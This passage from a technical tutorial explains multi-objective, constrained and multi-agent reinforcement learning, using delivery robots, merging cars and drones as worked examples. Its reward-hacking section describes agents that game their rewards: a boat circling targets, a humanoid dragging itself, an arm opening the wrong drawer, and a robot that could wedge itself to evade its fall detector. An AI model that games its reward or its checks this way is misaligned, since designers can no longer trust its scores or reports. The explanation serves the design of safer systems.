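Deep W-learning's average response was 4.75% faster than the deep Q-network's and about 6.4% faster than ε-greedy's, but its cost was 21% and 41% higher, respectively. The simplest method did best if both objectives matter equally. Rosero and colleagues caution that the differences between methods lie within the error bounds. They argue that separate objectives make it easier to adapt when priorities change, but the experiment did not test this because it kept the same two objectives throughout.

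The method is also limited to actions that some objective's network has proposed. If the delivery robot had to choose once between (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), the speed network would propose the first and the quiet network the last, so the robot could not choose the compromise. Over many steps, the system can alternate between the two extremes. It switched between configurations on the web server, which is why its results varied so much. Hayes and colleagues object more generally to treating objectives as competing agents, because a vote or contest is not guaranteed to produce the compromise the user wants.

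Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, use competition for a different problem, in which objectives appear and vanish while the system is running. Their example is a robot that feeds cats in a shelter. Each request for food is an objective with its own copy of a policy. The system adds a copy when a request arrives and removes one when a cat wanders off. At regular intervals the policies bid for control, and the highest bidder directs the robot until the next auction.

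Without a penalty on bids, every policy learns to bid high, so the system penalizes bids in proportion to their size. Let G be the difference that winning control makes to a policy's return, and ρ the penalty per unit bid. If the system penalizes only the winner, winning with a bid b is worth G − ρb, so a policy with G = 3 and ρ = 0.5 would do better to lose than to win with a bid above 6. Shabadi and Mallik prove that the policy with the most to gain wins in any equilibrium without random bidding, provided its lead over the others exceeds ρ and the maximum bid is high enough. If the system penalizes every bidder and at least three policies compete, the equilibrium involves random bids. The policy with the largest gain G₁ then wins with probability 1 − G₂ / (2G₁), where G₂ is the second-largest gain, so with gains of 10 and 8, the more urgent objective gets control only 60% of the time.

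In the simulated shelter, the score was the number of requests served minus the number that expired. The auction scored 72.5 when everyone paid and 49.4 when only the winner paid. Deep W-learning scored −10.3, and a single PPO policy scored at most −14.2. The auction also beat both alternatives on average in two Atari games in which each enemy ship counted as an objective. Policies trained with eight cats still worked well with up to fourteen. Shabadi and Mallik think Deep W-learning did badly because the objectives were so alike that its W-values gave little basis for choosing between them.

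These results concern many objectives of the same kind. The measure of success was the sum of their rewards, and no experiment tested feeding cats against a different kind of objective, such as avoiding people. The auction can also send the robot to one urgent cat in a far corner while several others go hungry together, a weakness that Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge. They suggest a fixed order of priority, with safety first, as future work; without it, a safety objective would have to win auctions like any other objective.

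### Why a frozen policy may still need its rewards

An ordinary policy uses rewards only in training, so engineers can remove the equipment that measures them once they freeze the policy. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) points out that a policy with a non-linear utility may still need rewards after deployment. For example, if the utility is the smaller of two totals, the best next action depends on which total is lower so far. The policy therefore needs an *augmented state*, which combines the current state with the discounted sum of the rewards received so far in the run.

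In their example, the first step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. The second step offers a choice between (4, 0) and (0, 4). A policy that uses the first reward can always pick the other one, which gives (4, 4) and a utility of 4 on every run. A policy that uses only the current state picks wrongly half the time and ends with (8, 0) or (0, 8), so its average utility is 2.

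Rewards may be difficult to measure after deployment. Vamplew and Foale mention robots that learned to fold clothes and open doors with extra instruments, such as thermal cameras and motion-capture sensors, to score their attempts. In a simulator, the reward may depend on internal variables that no physical sensor can measure. One solution is a reward model, a network trained alongside the policy to predict the reward for each step. In the example, it would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), every time. The policy was never trained on that total, and the total doesn't show which objective is behind, so the policy's average utility falls to 2 again.

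Vamplew and Foale then add another first action, which leads to a guaranteed total of (3, 3). A policy that can observe its rewards should ignore this action because it can get 4, but a policy that will have to work without observing them should take it, because 3 is better than 2. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend using the reward model during training as well, so that the policy learns to act on the information it will have once deployed. Their argument rests on these small examples rather than on experiments with robots, and the problem does not arise in every environment. In a fully deterministic one, for instance, the state may already determine the rewards so far.

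A failed reward sensor can therefore change the behaviour of a frozen policy even when the cameras and joint sensors still work. Suppose the sensor in the first example sticks and reports (4, 0) after the first step of every run. The policy then always chooses (0, 4), which is wrong half the time, and the average utility drops from 4 to 2. If a wiring fault swaps the two readings, the policy makes the wrong choice on every run and the utility is 0. If the sensor reports nothing and the total stays at (0, 0), the network receives an input that never occurred after the first step in training, and its choice is unpredictable.

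Some faults push a system towards the harm an objective was meant to prevent. Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward for quiet whenever its microphone picks up little noise. If the microphone fails and registers silence, the total for quiet rises at every step, however loud the robot is. The policy then favours actions that raise the total for speed, which is lower, so the robot drives faster and makes more noise. Repairing the microphone halfway through a run would not fully correct this, because the false rewards would still be in the total.

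A reward model would avoid the problem of the broken microphone, but its predictions reflect the conditions in which it was trained. If a worn wheel makes the robot louder, the predicted reward for quiet stays the same as when the wheel was new.

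## Should safety be part of the reward or a separate limit?

The delivery robot's engineers could trade safety against speed and quiet, or they could protect it from the trade-off. A *weighted penalty* subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every fall. A *constraint* keeps falls separate from the reward and rules out any policy that causes more than a set number of them. *Lexicographic ordering* compares policies on safety first and uses the reward only to break ties.

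These designs can lead to different behaviour. Without a penalty for falling, the dry ramp gives an average return of 9.8 and causes 0.02 falls per run. Suppose the level path still returns 6.2 with no falls, and the operator tolerates one fall in a thousand runs. With a weighted penalty, the robot takes the ramp on every run if the penalty per fall is below 180, and the path on every run if it is above 180. Under the constraint, it can take the ramp on 5% of runs, because 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 falls per run, and its average return is 6.38. Under lexicographic ordering, it always takes the path.

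### How a limit turns into a price

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit d to the ordinary kind. For the robot, the cost is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. If J(π) is a policy's expected return and J_c(π) its expected total cost, the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

PPO cannot solve this directly, because it maximises a single number. The usual solution is to combine the two quantities in a *Lagrangian*:

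L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ( J_c(π) − d )

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks the multiplier λ ≥ 0 that minimizes L. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower L indefinitely by raising λ. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = J(π). The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

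In practice, the algorithm reverses the order, fixing λ first and then looking for the best policy. The term λd is then a constant, so the best policy is the one with the highest expected return for the reward

r(s, a) − λc(s, a)

This is an ordinary reward with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost, so PPO can maximise it. Let g(λ) be the highest L that any policy reaches at a given λ. Its slope is d − J_c, and moving λ downhill gives the update

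λ ← max( 0, λ + α( J_c − d ) )

where α is the step size. The penalty rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy has room to spare. For the robot, the right value is λ = 180. Both routes then have a penalised return of 6.2, and adding λd = 0.18 gives 6.38, exactly what the best constrained policy earns. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites a 2019 proof that this agreement holds for constrained Markov decision processes in general.

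A constraint solved this way becomes a weighted penalty whose size the algorithm learns. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the penalty for violating the constraint. The main advantage is that people specify a limit instead of a penalty, and an operator can judge "one fall in a thousand runs" more easily than "a fall loses 180 points". *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out that the method still uses a weighted sum of averages. It therefore has the same difficulty with compromises that no weighted sum selects.

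The updates can also overshoot. Suppose α = 100, λ starts at 0, and the algorithm finds the best policy afresh after every update. The robot takes the ramp at first, so λ rises by 100 × (0.02 − 0.001) = 1.9 per update. After 95 updates, λ passes 180 and the robot switches to the path. Then λ falls by 0.1 per update until the ramp looks better again. In the long run, the robot uses the ramp in one update out of twenty, which meets the limit on average over training. But if the engineers freeze the policy while it favours the ramp, the robot will always take the ramp and fall 20 times as often as the limit allows. PPO's smaller policy changes make the switches less abrupt, but *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) still lists oscillation as a drawback of adapting the weight.

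*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) includes PPO-Lagrangian among the notable constrained methods. It alternates PPO's policy updates with this update of λ. Constrained policy optimisation, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, builds the limit into each policy update instead. Like trust region policy optimisation, it searches for the best new policy within a small distance of the current one, but only among policies whose predicted cost is within the limit. If it finds none, it takes a step that reduces the cost, regardless of the reward. Its predictions are approximate, so the new policy can still exceed the limit.

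### The right price depends on the conditions

The constraint's *shadow price* is the penalty at which the robot's two routes are equally good. It equals the reward the robot gives up for each fall it avoids. On dry ground, the shadow price is 3.6 / 0.02 = 180. In the rain, when the robot falls on 20% of its attempts at the ramp and the ramp returns 8.0 before penalties, it is 1.8 / 0.2 = 9.

Engineers who set the penalty in wet weather might therefore choose 50 and see no falls. If they then trained the robot for dry ground with the same penalty, the ramp would score 9.8 − 1 = 8.8, and the robot would take it on every run. The penalty fails in dry weather because each attempt is so unlikely to end in a fall that preventing one means giving up a lot of reward.

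Chen and colleagues measured this effect in simulated buildings, where a controller had to keep every room within a comfortable temperature range while minimizing energy use and carbon emissions. Using model predictive control, they first compared a strict limit on the predicted temperature with a penalty for leaving the range. A penalty chosen on 30 training scenarios scored 0.2% better than the strict limit on those scenarios, but 3.9% worse on 48 new buildings. The gap reached 11.6% in Phoenix and disappeared in Denver. A penalty ten times as large matched the strict limit everywhere.

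A penalty in the reward sometimes works better than a strict limit. When Chen and colleagues rescored the same runs with much less weight on comfort, the penalty scored up to 28% better than the limit, because the limit gave up more to keep every room in range than the added comfort was now worth. Accepting a slightly cold office for a better overall score is sensible, but an operator may refuse to make the same trade with injuries.

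*CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalties can make learning noisier and the policy too cautious. If the delivery robot's penalty for a fall were 10,000, one fall would outweigh a thousand deliveries, and each update would depend mostly on whether the latest batch included a fall.

Chen and colleagues also trained PPO policies on the building task. With a fixed penalty, the policy never learned to keep the rooms in range, even though the penalty was nearly four times the shadow price. They suspect that sharing one reward across all the rooms obscured each room's contribution. With a learned multiplier, discomfort ended at less than a tenth of its level under the fixed penalty. Late in training, however, discomfort rose again in the test scenarios while still falling in the training scenarios, and it finished well above the limit. Each method had two long runs, so the results are better evidence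 that such failures happen than of how common they are.

### What an average limit allows

Suppose a robot makes 100 trips, and its average cost per trip must not exceed 0.1. A policy meets this limit if it has a cost of 0.1 on every trip, perhaps because the robot brushes against a hedge. A policy also meets it if it has a cost of 0 on 99 trips and 10 on the remaining one, when the robot hits a cyclist.

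| Policy | Average cost | Highest cost on any trip | Average of the worst 5 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cost on every trip | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One serious accident | 0.1 | 10 | 2 |

The standard definition of J_c is an average of this kind. It usually also discounts later costs, so with γ = 0.9 a collision 22 steps away counts about a tenth as much as an immediate one. An average can also hide who bears the harm. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery company that delivers to only one of its two clients on each run, chosen at random, so the other gets nothing on that run.

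A limit on each trip rules out the serious accident, and a limit on each step is stricter. Kushwaha and colleagues note that engineers can express a step limit by ending the run in a failure state with a heavy penalty as soon as the policy breaks it. The penalty only discourages violations, so engineers often add a separate component that blocks unsafe actions.

For limits on the total cost of a run, *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) discusses methods that add the cost so far to the state, so the policy can take account of how close it is to the limit. One such method leaves the reward unchanged until the total passes the limit, then subtracts a penalty for the whole accumulated cost in a single step. The network that estimates returns therefore has to learn a sudden drop at the limit. Even after training ends, the policy needs a working cost sensor because the accumulated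 cost is one of its inputs. Some multi-objective policies still need their rewards for the same reason.

Where accidents are unavoidable, a limit can apply to the worst cases. *Conditional value at risk* is the average cost over a chosen fraction of the worst trips, such as the worst 5% in the table. A limit of 1 on this number would reject the policy with the serious accident and accept the other. But it is still an average, so a cost of 10 once in a hundred trips and a cost of 1,000 once in ten thousand both give 10 over the worst 1%. Engineers also need many trips to estimate it, because 100 trips include only one from the worst 1%.

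### When a manoeuvre stops being worth the risk

A limit on the worst cases still depends on training having used the right probabilities. Suppose a car receives a reward of 3 for merging into a small gap, 0 for waiting, and a penalty of 20 for causing harm. On dry roads the chance of harm is 0.1, so the expected reward for merging is 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 1, and the policy merges. Rain raises the chance to 0.3, which lowers the expected reward to 3 − 0.3 × 20 = −3. The policy should wait whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.15. But if the policy is frozen and its inputs do not distinguish wet roads from dry ones, it will keep merging in the rain.

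A constraint would not have prevented this. If the designers had limited the chance of harm to 0.1 per merge, the policy would have met the limit exactly in training and exceeded it threefold in the rain. The multiplier λ cannot correct this unless learning continues after deployment, because a frozen policy keeps the behaviour that λ produced in training.

Setting the penalty for harm above 30 would make the policy wait in all weather, and so would training it equally on wet and dry roads. With that mix, the average chance of harm would be 0.2, and merging would be worth −1. Either way, the car would be safe in the rain but would pass up good gaps on dry days. To wait in the rain and still merge on dry days, it needs some way to detect the rain.

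### Putting safety before everything else

Lexicographic ordering avoids having to decide how much reward justifies a given risk, but in the strict version no amount of reward can make up for any increase in risk. If the delivery robot had a one-in-a-million chance of falling on the level path, it would do best to stay in its depot. Networks also estimate risk imperfectly, so when two routes are about equally safe, small errors in the estimates will determine which one the robot takes, regardless of reward.

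Practical versions therefore allow a tolerance and treat all policies below a certain risk as equally safe. This is very close to a constraint, but the two differ when no action can meet the limit. On a cold morning, for example, it may be impossible to warm a room to its comfort range within five minutes, and a strict limit then leaves the controller with no permitted action. Chen and colleagues' controller handles this case lexicographically, minimising the violation first and the energy cost second. A robot that has already started to slip needs a similar rule, because the limit alone does not specify which bad outcome is preferable.

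### Reward hacking and missing objectives

All these designs assume that the reward and costs measure what the engineers care about. *Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates cases in which the reward is flawed from those in which the designers left out a constraint. In an example of the first, a simulated boat scored more points by circling three reappearing targets than by finishing its race. In an example of the second, researchers looking for varied ways of walking removed the rule that ended a simulated humanoid's run when it fell. The humanoid dropped to the ground at once and pushed itself along with its hips, hardly using its feet.

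In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that ordinary checks would have missed. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a neural network that scores camera images against an instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, a change within the margin of error.

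Luo and colleagues also found the effect on a physical arm, which they tested 120 times under each condition. Training with Robometer raised success from 10.8% to 17.5% and wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. After training on true completion, the wrong-drawer rate was 10.0%.

Their explanation is that opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, whereas most failures look like nothing happening. In an idealised form of this training, which penalises departures from the original policy, the new probability of an outcome is proportional to

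old probability × e^(score / β)

where β sets the strength of that penalty. Suppose success and the wrong drawer both score 0.6, other failures score 0.2, and β is 0.5. Starting rates of 17% for success, 14% for the wrong drawer and 69% for other failures then become 27%, 23% and 50%. Training turns harmless failures into successes and wrong-drawer failures together. An engineer who checked Robometer beforehand would have been reassured, because it scored a success above a failure in 85% of comparisons. When the failure was a wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%.

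Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by redrawing the images with every object the instruction did not mention back in its original place, then scoring them again. A wrong-drawer run no longer looked like progress, and the rate on the physical arm was 10.8%. A separate limit on wrong drawers would also have required someone to think of the problem, because penalties, constraints and priority orderings all leave out any harm that nobody lists.

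Training can exploit a cost detector just as it can exploit a reward. If the delivery robot counts a fall only when its body tilts past 60 degrees, a policy could reduce the count by wedging the robot against a wall at 50 degrees.

### Is one number enough?

Researchers disagree about whether a single reward can express everything a designer might want. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward could account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They argued that a single number can represent weighted objectives and risk aversion, and that solving the general problem of maximising reward would also solve such special cases.

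In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that vectors are the general case, since a single number is a vector of length one. They pointed out that weighted sums miss some compromises and that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering. They also argued that a system that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost immediately when its goals change. Even if a single reward could produce general intelligence, they thought the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour would be unacceptable.

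Bowling, Martin and colleagues later proved in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that a single reward computed from the latest step can represent a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. This gives Silver's side its best argument, because anyone who accepts the axioms loses nothing by using one reward. The first four axioms allow some non-linear utilities. For example, if the utility is the smaller of two totals, the reward at each step can be the change in that minimum. However, that reward depends on the history, and the fifth axiom excludes such cases unless the observations include the running totals.

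The safety designs conflict with two of the other axioms. A strict lexicographic ordering breaks *continuity*, which requires that some chance of harm be small enough for a delivery to be just worth it. An average limit breaks *independence*, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses a preference between them. The delivery robot's operator prefers always taking the path to always taking the ramp, because always taking the ramp breaks the limit. But the operator also prefers taking the ramp on 5% of runs and the path on the rest to always taking the path, because this mix meets the limit and earns more.

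Someone who agrees with Silver could call the operator inconsistent. Every trip down the ramp has the same risk and benefit, so if one is worth taking, they all are, and the operator should decide how bad a fall is compared with the benefit of a trip. Someone who agrees with Vamplew could answer that limits often come from a law or contract, and that people may reasonably refuse to assign a value to an injury.

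Even if Silver's side is right about the axioms, separate signals have a practical advantage because a combined score can hide a violation. With a penalty of 180 per fall, an average score of 6.2 could come from a robot that never falls or from one that falls on 2% of its runs.

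## How do several agents learn in the same environment?

The right penalty for a fall depended on the weather, which the delivery robot could not influence. When several agents learn together, each agent's conditions also depend on what the others do, so when one agent improves, it changes the problem the others have to solve.

### Markov games

A *Markov game* extends the Markov decision process to N agents. Each agent i has its own actions and its own reward, and both the next state and the rewards depend on what all the agents do:

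P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) and rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N)

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, all agents receive the same reward. Usually none of them can observe the whole state, which makes the problem a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process* (Dec-POMDP). *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a problem in which each agent chooses its actions from the history of its own observations and actions. A drone behind a hill, for example, has to rely on its own history and whatever its teammates transmit.

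A single controller could in principle choose every agent's action, but the number of combined actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, as Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) note in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The 67 gantries on Interstate 24 can each show one of five speed limits, which makes 5⁶⁷ combinations, or about 7 × 10⁴⁶. If each gantry has its own policy, each policy chooses among only five actions.

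### The road stays the same, but the best action changes

Suppose two cars reach a merge at the same time. The table gives one car's reward.

| | Other car goes | Other car yields |
|---|---|---|
| This car goes | −10 | 2 |
| This car yields | 0 | −1 |

If the other car yields with probability p, going is worth 2p − 10(1 − p) = 12p − 10, and yielding is worth −p. When the other car yields 90% of the time, going is worth 0.8 and yielding −0.9, so this car should go. When the other car yields half the time, going is worth −4 and yielding −0.5, so this car should yield. The better action switches at p = 10/13, or about 77%, even though the road, the cars and the rewards stay the same.

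Each learner therefore makes the environment non-stationary for the other. Suppose both cars begin by yielding 90% of the time. Going then earns each car more reward than yielding, but if both switch to always going, they collide every time. Yielding then earns more, but if both switch to always yielding, they both wait at every merge, so going becomes the better choice again. Smaller updates avoid these swings, but each car is still learning about a partner whose behavior is also changing.

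Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither car can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Either car A always goes and car B always yields, or the reverse. Each outcome is a *convention*, one of several workable ways to coordinate. Which one the cars learn can depend on chance. If A goes slightly more often than B early on, yielding becomes more attractive to B, which makes going more attractive to A.

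Suppose one company's cars learn that the car on the main road goes first, and another company's cars learn that the car on the ramp does. When cars from the same company meet, each averages a reward of 1, because it earns 2 in one position and 0 in the other. When cars from different companies meet, both go in half the cases and both yield in the other half, so the average reward is −5.5. Each company could test its own cars thoroughly without finding this problem.

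### Independent learners

The simplest method is to let each agent learn alone and treat the others as part of the environment. In independent Q-learning, each agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

where α is the step size and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The merge ends the run, so the future term is zero. Suppose a car has learned the correct values for a partner that yields 90% of the time, 0.8 for going and −0.9 for yielding, and that α = 0.1. The partner then changes and starts to go every time. The first collision lowers the estimate for going to 0.8 + 0.1 × (−10 − 0.8) = −0.28, and the second lowers it to −1.25. Only then does the car start to yield.

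If the partner later goes back to yielding, the first car may not learn that it can now go. Its estimate for yielding settles near −1, which is still better than its estimate of −1.25 for going. The estimate for going doesn't change until the car tries going again, so the two cars can wait for each other indefinitely.

Independent learning needs no access to other agents' observations or policies. Gross and colleagues note that it lets each agent specialise, but that the number of networks grows with the number of agents and training usually takes longer. If engineers freeze the policies, each will work after deployment only while its partners behave roughly as they did at the end of training.

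*Parameter sharing* gives all agents the same network, as on Interstate 24, which reduces the amount of training because every agent's experience improves the same policy. But if two merging cars have the same network and receive the same input, they choose each action with the same probability. Their best policy is then to yield at random about 85% of the time, which gives each car an average reward of −0.69, compared with 1 under a convention. The input must include something that tells the cars apart, such as which one is on the ramp. Li and colleagues found that parameter sharing often made performance worse, and they recommend it only for agents of the same kind.

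### Training together and acting apart

A simulator can supply information that no agent will have on the road. *Centralised training with decentralised execution* uses this information to train a *critic*, a network that estimates the return, while each policy receives only what its own agent will observe once deployed. Engineers then deploy the policies without the critic.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler, 2026) uses a method of this kind, MADDPG, to train drones to collect data from sensors on the ground. The drones first act in the simulator, which records every drone's observations and actions, along with the team's reward. The algorithm then trains the critic to predict the reward plus the discounted value of the next step. Finally, it adjusts the policy to give each drone a heading and speed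 for which the critic predicts a higher value.

In the merging example, such a critic would learn a value for each of the four combinations of actions. Those values stay correct however often the other car yields, so the critic does not have to relearn them when that car's policy changes. The benefit is smaller in longer tasks, because the return from a combination of actions also depends on what the agents do afterwards.

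The non-stationarity can return after deployment, because each policy learned to work with particular teammates and no longer has a critic to account for changes in them. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* that this kind of training leaves teams highly vulnerable to malfunctions. Agents learn what to expect from teammates they may not be able to observe, and a fault makes those expectations wrong.

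### Who deserves the credit?

A shared reward measures how well the team did but not how much each agent contributed. Working out each agent's contribution is the *credit assignment* problem. If one delivery robot earns a reward of 10 for completing a delivery while another incurs a penalty of 4 for blocking a doorway, both receive 6, and training may reinforce blocking the doorway.

Separate rewards make each agent's contribution clearer but may not serve the team. A robot that earns a reward only for its own deliveries has a reason to push through the doorway first. One solution is to keep the team reward and ask what would have happened if a single agent had acted differently:

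Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | s) Q(s, a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here a is the combination of actions the agents took, a₋ᵢ is the actions of all agents except i, and the sum runs over the actions agent i could have taken. Suppose the merging cars are a team whose reward is the sum of their individual rewards, and each car currently goes half the time. Car A goes, car B yields, and the team earns 2. If A had yielded, the team would have earned −2, so A's average over its two options is 0 and its advantage is 2. If B had gone, the team would have earned −20, so B's average is −9 and its advantage is 11. Training therefore reinforces B's decision to yield more strongly than A's decision to go, because B's decision prevented a crash.

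Agent failures create another difficulty because a drone's work may contribute to team rewards that arrive after it has crashed. Lamenza and colleagues discuss an earlier method that credits the drone for those rewards. Their own method does not, but they found no evidence that this mattered in their task.

### Splitting the team's value

Another approach to credit assignment is to learn a value for each agent and combine these into an estimate for the team. A *value decomposition network* adds them:

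Q_team = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + … + Q_N(o_N, a_N)

where oᵢ is agent i's observation. In service, each agent picks the action with its own highest value, without needing to communicate, and the sum is then as high as possible. This works well if two robots are picking items in separate aisles. It works badly for the merge, where the best action for one car depends on the other. The table shows the closest fit that a sum can achieve if the training data contain the four outcomes equally often.

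| Car A | Car B | Team reward | Closest fit by a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes | Goes | −20 | −13.5 |
| Goes | Yields | 2 | −4.5 |
| Yields | Goes | 2 | −4.5 |
| Yields | Yields | −2 | 4.5 |

Going has a low value for both cars because it sometimes leads to a crash. Both cars therefore yield, although it would be better if either one went while the other yielded.

QMIX, which Tabish Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the sum with a network that can combine the values in more complicated ways. It keeps one restriction, that raising an individual value must never lower the team's value:

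∂Q_team / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0

This restriction guarantees that the agents' separate best choices together form the joint action the network rates best for the team. It also forces the network, in a given state, to rank A's two actions in the same order whatever B does. But the team does better if A goes when B yields and yields when B goes. With the same data, the closest fit gives all three crash-free outcomes a value of 0.67, so it does not rank a convention above both cars waiting. Real training data come mostly from actions the agents already favour, so the cars may still settle on a convention, but the method does not ensure it.

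Once deployed, both methods rely on every agent choosing its own highest-valued action. If a fault stops one agent from doing so, the others' choices may no longer be the best.

### PPO with a shared critic

Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) applies PPO's clipped update to each agent's policy and uses a critic that receives information from the whole team. *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with independent PPO, in which each agent has its own critic and only its own observations. The shared critic can predict a poor result that was likely from the start, for instance because a teammate was far from its target, so the algorithm is less likely to attribute that result to an agent's action.

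This critic estimates the value of a situation rather than of each combination of actions, so agents that share a reward all get the same advantage after each step. Credit assignment therefore still depends on averaging over many runs. PPO's clip also applies to each agent's policy separately, so small changes in each policy can combine into a large change in what the team does. If ten agents each make an action 1.2 times as likely, the combination becomes 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as likely.

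The shared critic is not used after deployment, but the policies may still depend on communication. On Interstate 24, for example, each gantry needs data from its neighbours.

### Learning from copies

All these methods need other agents to train with. In *self-play*, these agents are copies of the policy being trained. In a driving simulator, a copy controls every car. The algorithm updates the policy from the resulting experience, and the new version replaces the copies. Some forms of self-play also keep older copies as partners. Engineers don't have to write rules for the other drivers, and the partners improve along with the policy.

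Self-play has worked well for two-player games such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A perfect strategy in such a game is safe against any opponent, although training rarely produces one. Merging in traffic has no such strategy, because mixing conventions is dangerous even if each works perfectly when every car follows it. A high score in self-play therefore shows only that a policy works with copies of itself. Engineers can pair policies from separate training runs to check whether their conventions are compatible, but real traffic also includes people and other companies' cars.

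Gross and colleagues use the term *coordination failure* for a bad result caused by incompatible choices rather than by one agent's inability to act well. They look for such failures by comparing the agents' highest Q-values at the start of a run. If two teammates share a reward but one network predicts a return of 100 and the other 20, the situation is worth testing. In most of the configurations they tried, across four simulated environments, this method found more low-reward runs than random testing or a genetic search. However, it would miss the crash of the two companies' cars. If both companies had trained on the team's reward, each network would predict 2 just before the crash, so the comparison would show no difference.

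### When a teammate fails

Lamenza and colleagues tested what happens when drones drop out. In their simulation, one to eight drones visit up to 36 sensors, and each sensor transmits its data when a drone comes within 20 metres. The team receives a reward of 10 for each new sensor it visits. On steps when it visits no new sensor, it receives a penalty equal to the fraction of sensors not yet visited.

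An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs, so engineers have to fill a missing drone's inputs with a number such as −1, which the network may treat as real data. Lamenza and colleagues used a network that accepts lists of different lengths and ignores empty places. They also trained it more often on small teams, since a mission with eight drones produces eight times as much experience per step as a mission with one. This raised the success rate by 3 percentage points on average, and by 9.7 points for a lone drone, compared with choosing all team sizes equally often.

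They then compared this policy with one trained only on teams of five. Neither policy's training included drone failures. Each test began with five drones, and the researchers varied the chance that each drone would fail at each step, always leaving at least one in the air. As failures became more likely, the success rate dropped sharply for the policy trained only on teams of five but stayed high for the one trained on varied teams. In another test, the policy trained on varied teams completed 99.60% of missions when no drones failed and 99.66% when each drone had a 0.2% chance of failing at each step. Training with failures did not consistently improve results, probably because a team of five that loses a drone becomes a team of four, which training had already covered.

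Agents can have a high success rate and still coordinate poorly. In a separate test of the same method, two drones took 149 seconds on average, while one drone alone took 119. Each result comes from a single training run, so another run might turn out differently.

The simulated failures were easy to handle because a failed drone immediately vanished from its teammates' observations. In practice, a drone that stops transmitting might have crashed or just be out of radio range, and a drone with a damaged motor might keep reporting its position as normal.

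Mguni and colleagues trained agents to cope with teammates that malfunction but keep acting. During training, a separate learned policy decides when a fault occurs and which agent it affects. The faulty agent then acts either at random or in the way that does the most harm. The policy receives a penalty for each fault it triggers, so it learns to use faults where they cause the most damage. At a simulated road junction, it triggered them at the crossings and the entry and exit points. Without the penalty, faults could occur everywhere, and the agents might become too cautious. The largest gains they report are 116.7% on a benchmark based on the game StarCraft and 44.6% in a foraging game.

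### When messages go missing

Kafadar and colleagues tested the effect of lost messages in five simulated tasks with up to four agents. In one task, the first agent can observe the target but not its own position, and the second can observe the agents' positions but not the target. A network predicts any missing observations from earlier ones. The ordinary version of this network gives every training step equal weight, while the new version gives more weight to steps with a high advantage, to focus on behaviour the policy is likely to keep. The table shows the average return, where values closer to zero are better.

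| Messages that arrive | Ordinary predictor | New predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −24.4 | −24.3 |
| 20% | −35.9 | −26.3 |
| 0% | −102.6 | −37.5 |

With the new predictor, the team performed well when four messages in five were missing, though losing all of them still hurt its performance. In two of the other tasks, losing every message made almost no difference with either predictor. The policy receives predictions as if they were real observations, with nothing to indicate that a message is missing. A car using such a policy could not respond to less certain information by slowing down.

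Agents that act on old information can do worse than agents that receive none. In *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026), a coordinator sends four simulated agents their next destinations. The agents follow fixed rules rather than learned policies, so the results show how much the task depends on messages. With perfect communication, the agents reached 96.7% of their destinations. With 80% of messages lost, they reached 10.0%, and sending every message twice raised this to 21.9%. Without messages, they wandered at random and reached 3.6%. When their information about one another could go 20 steps without an update, they reached 2.5%.

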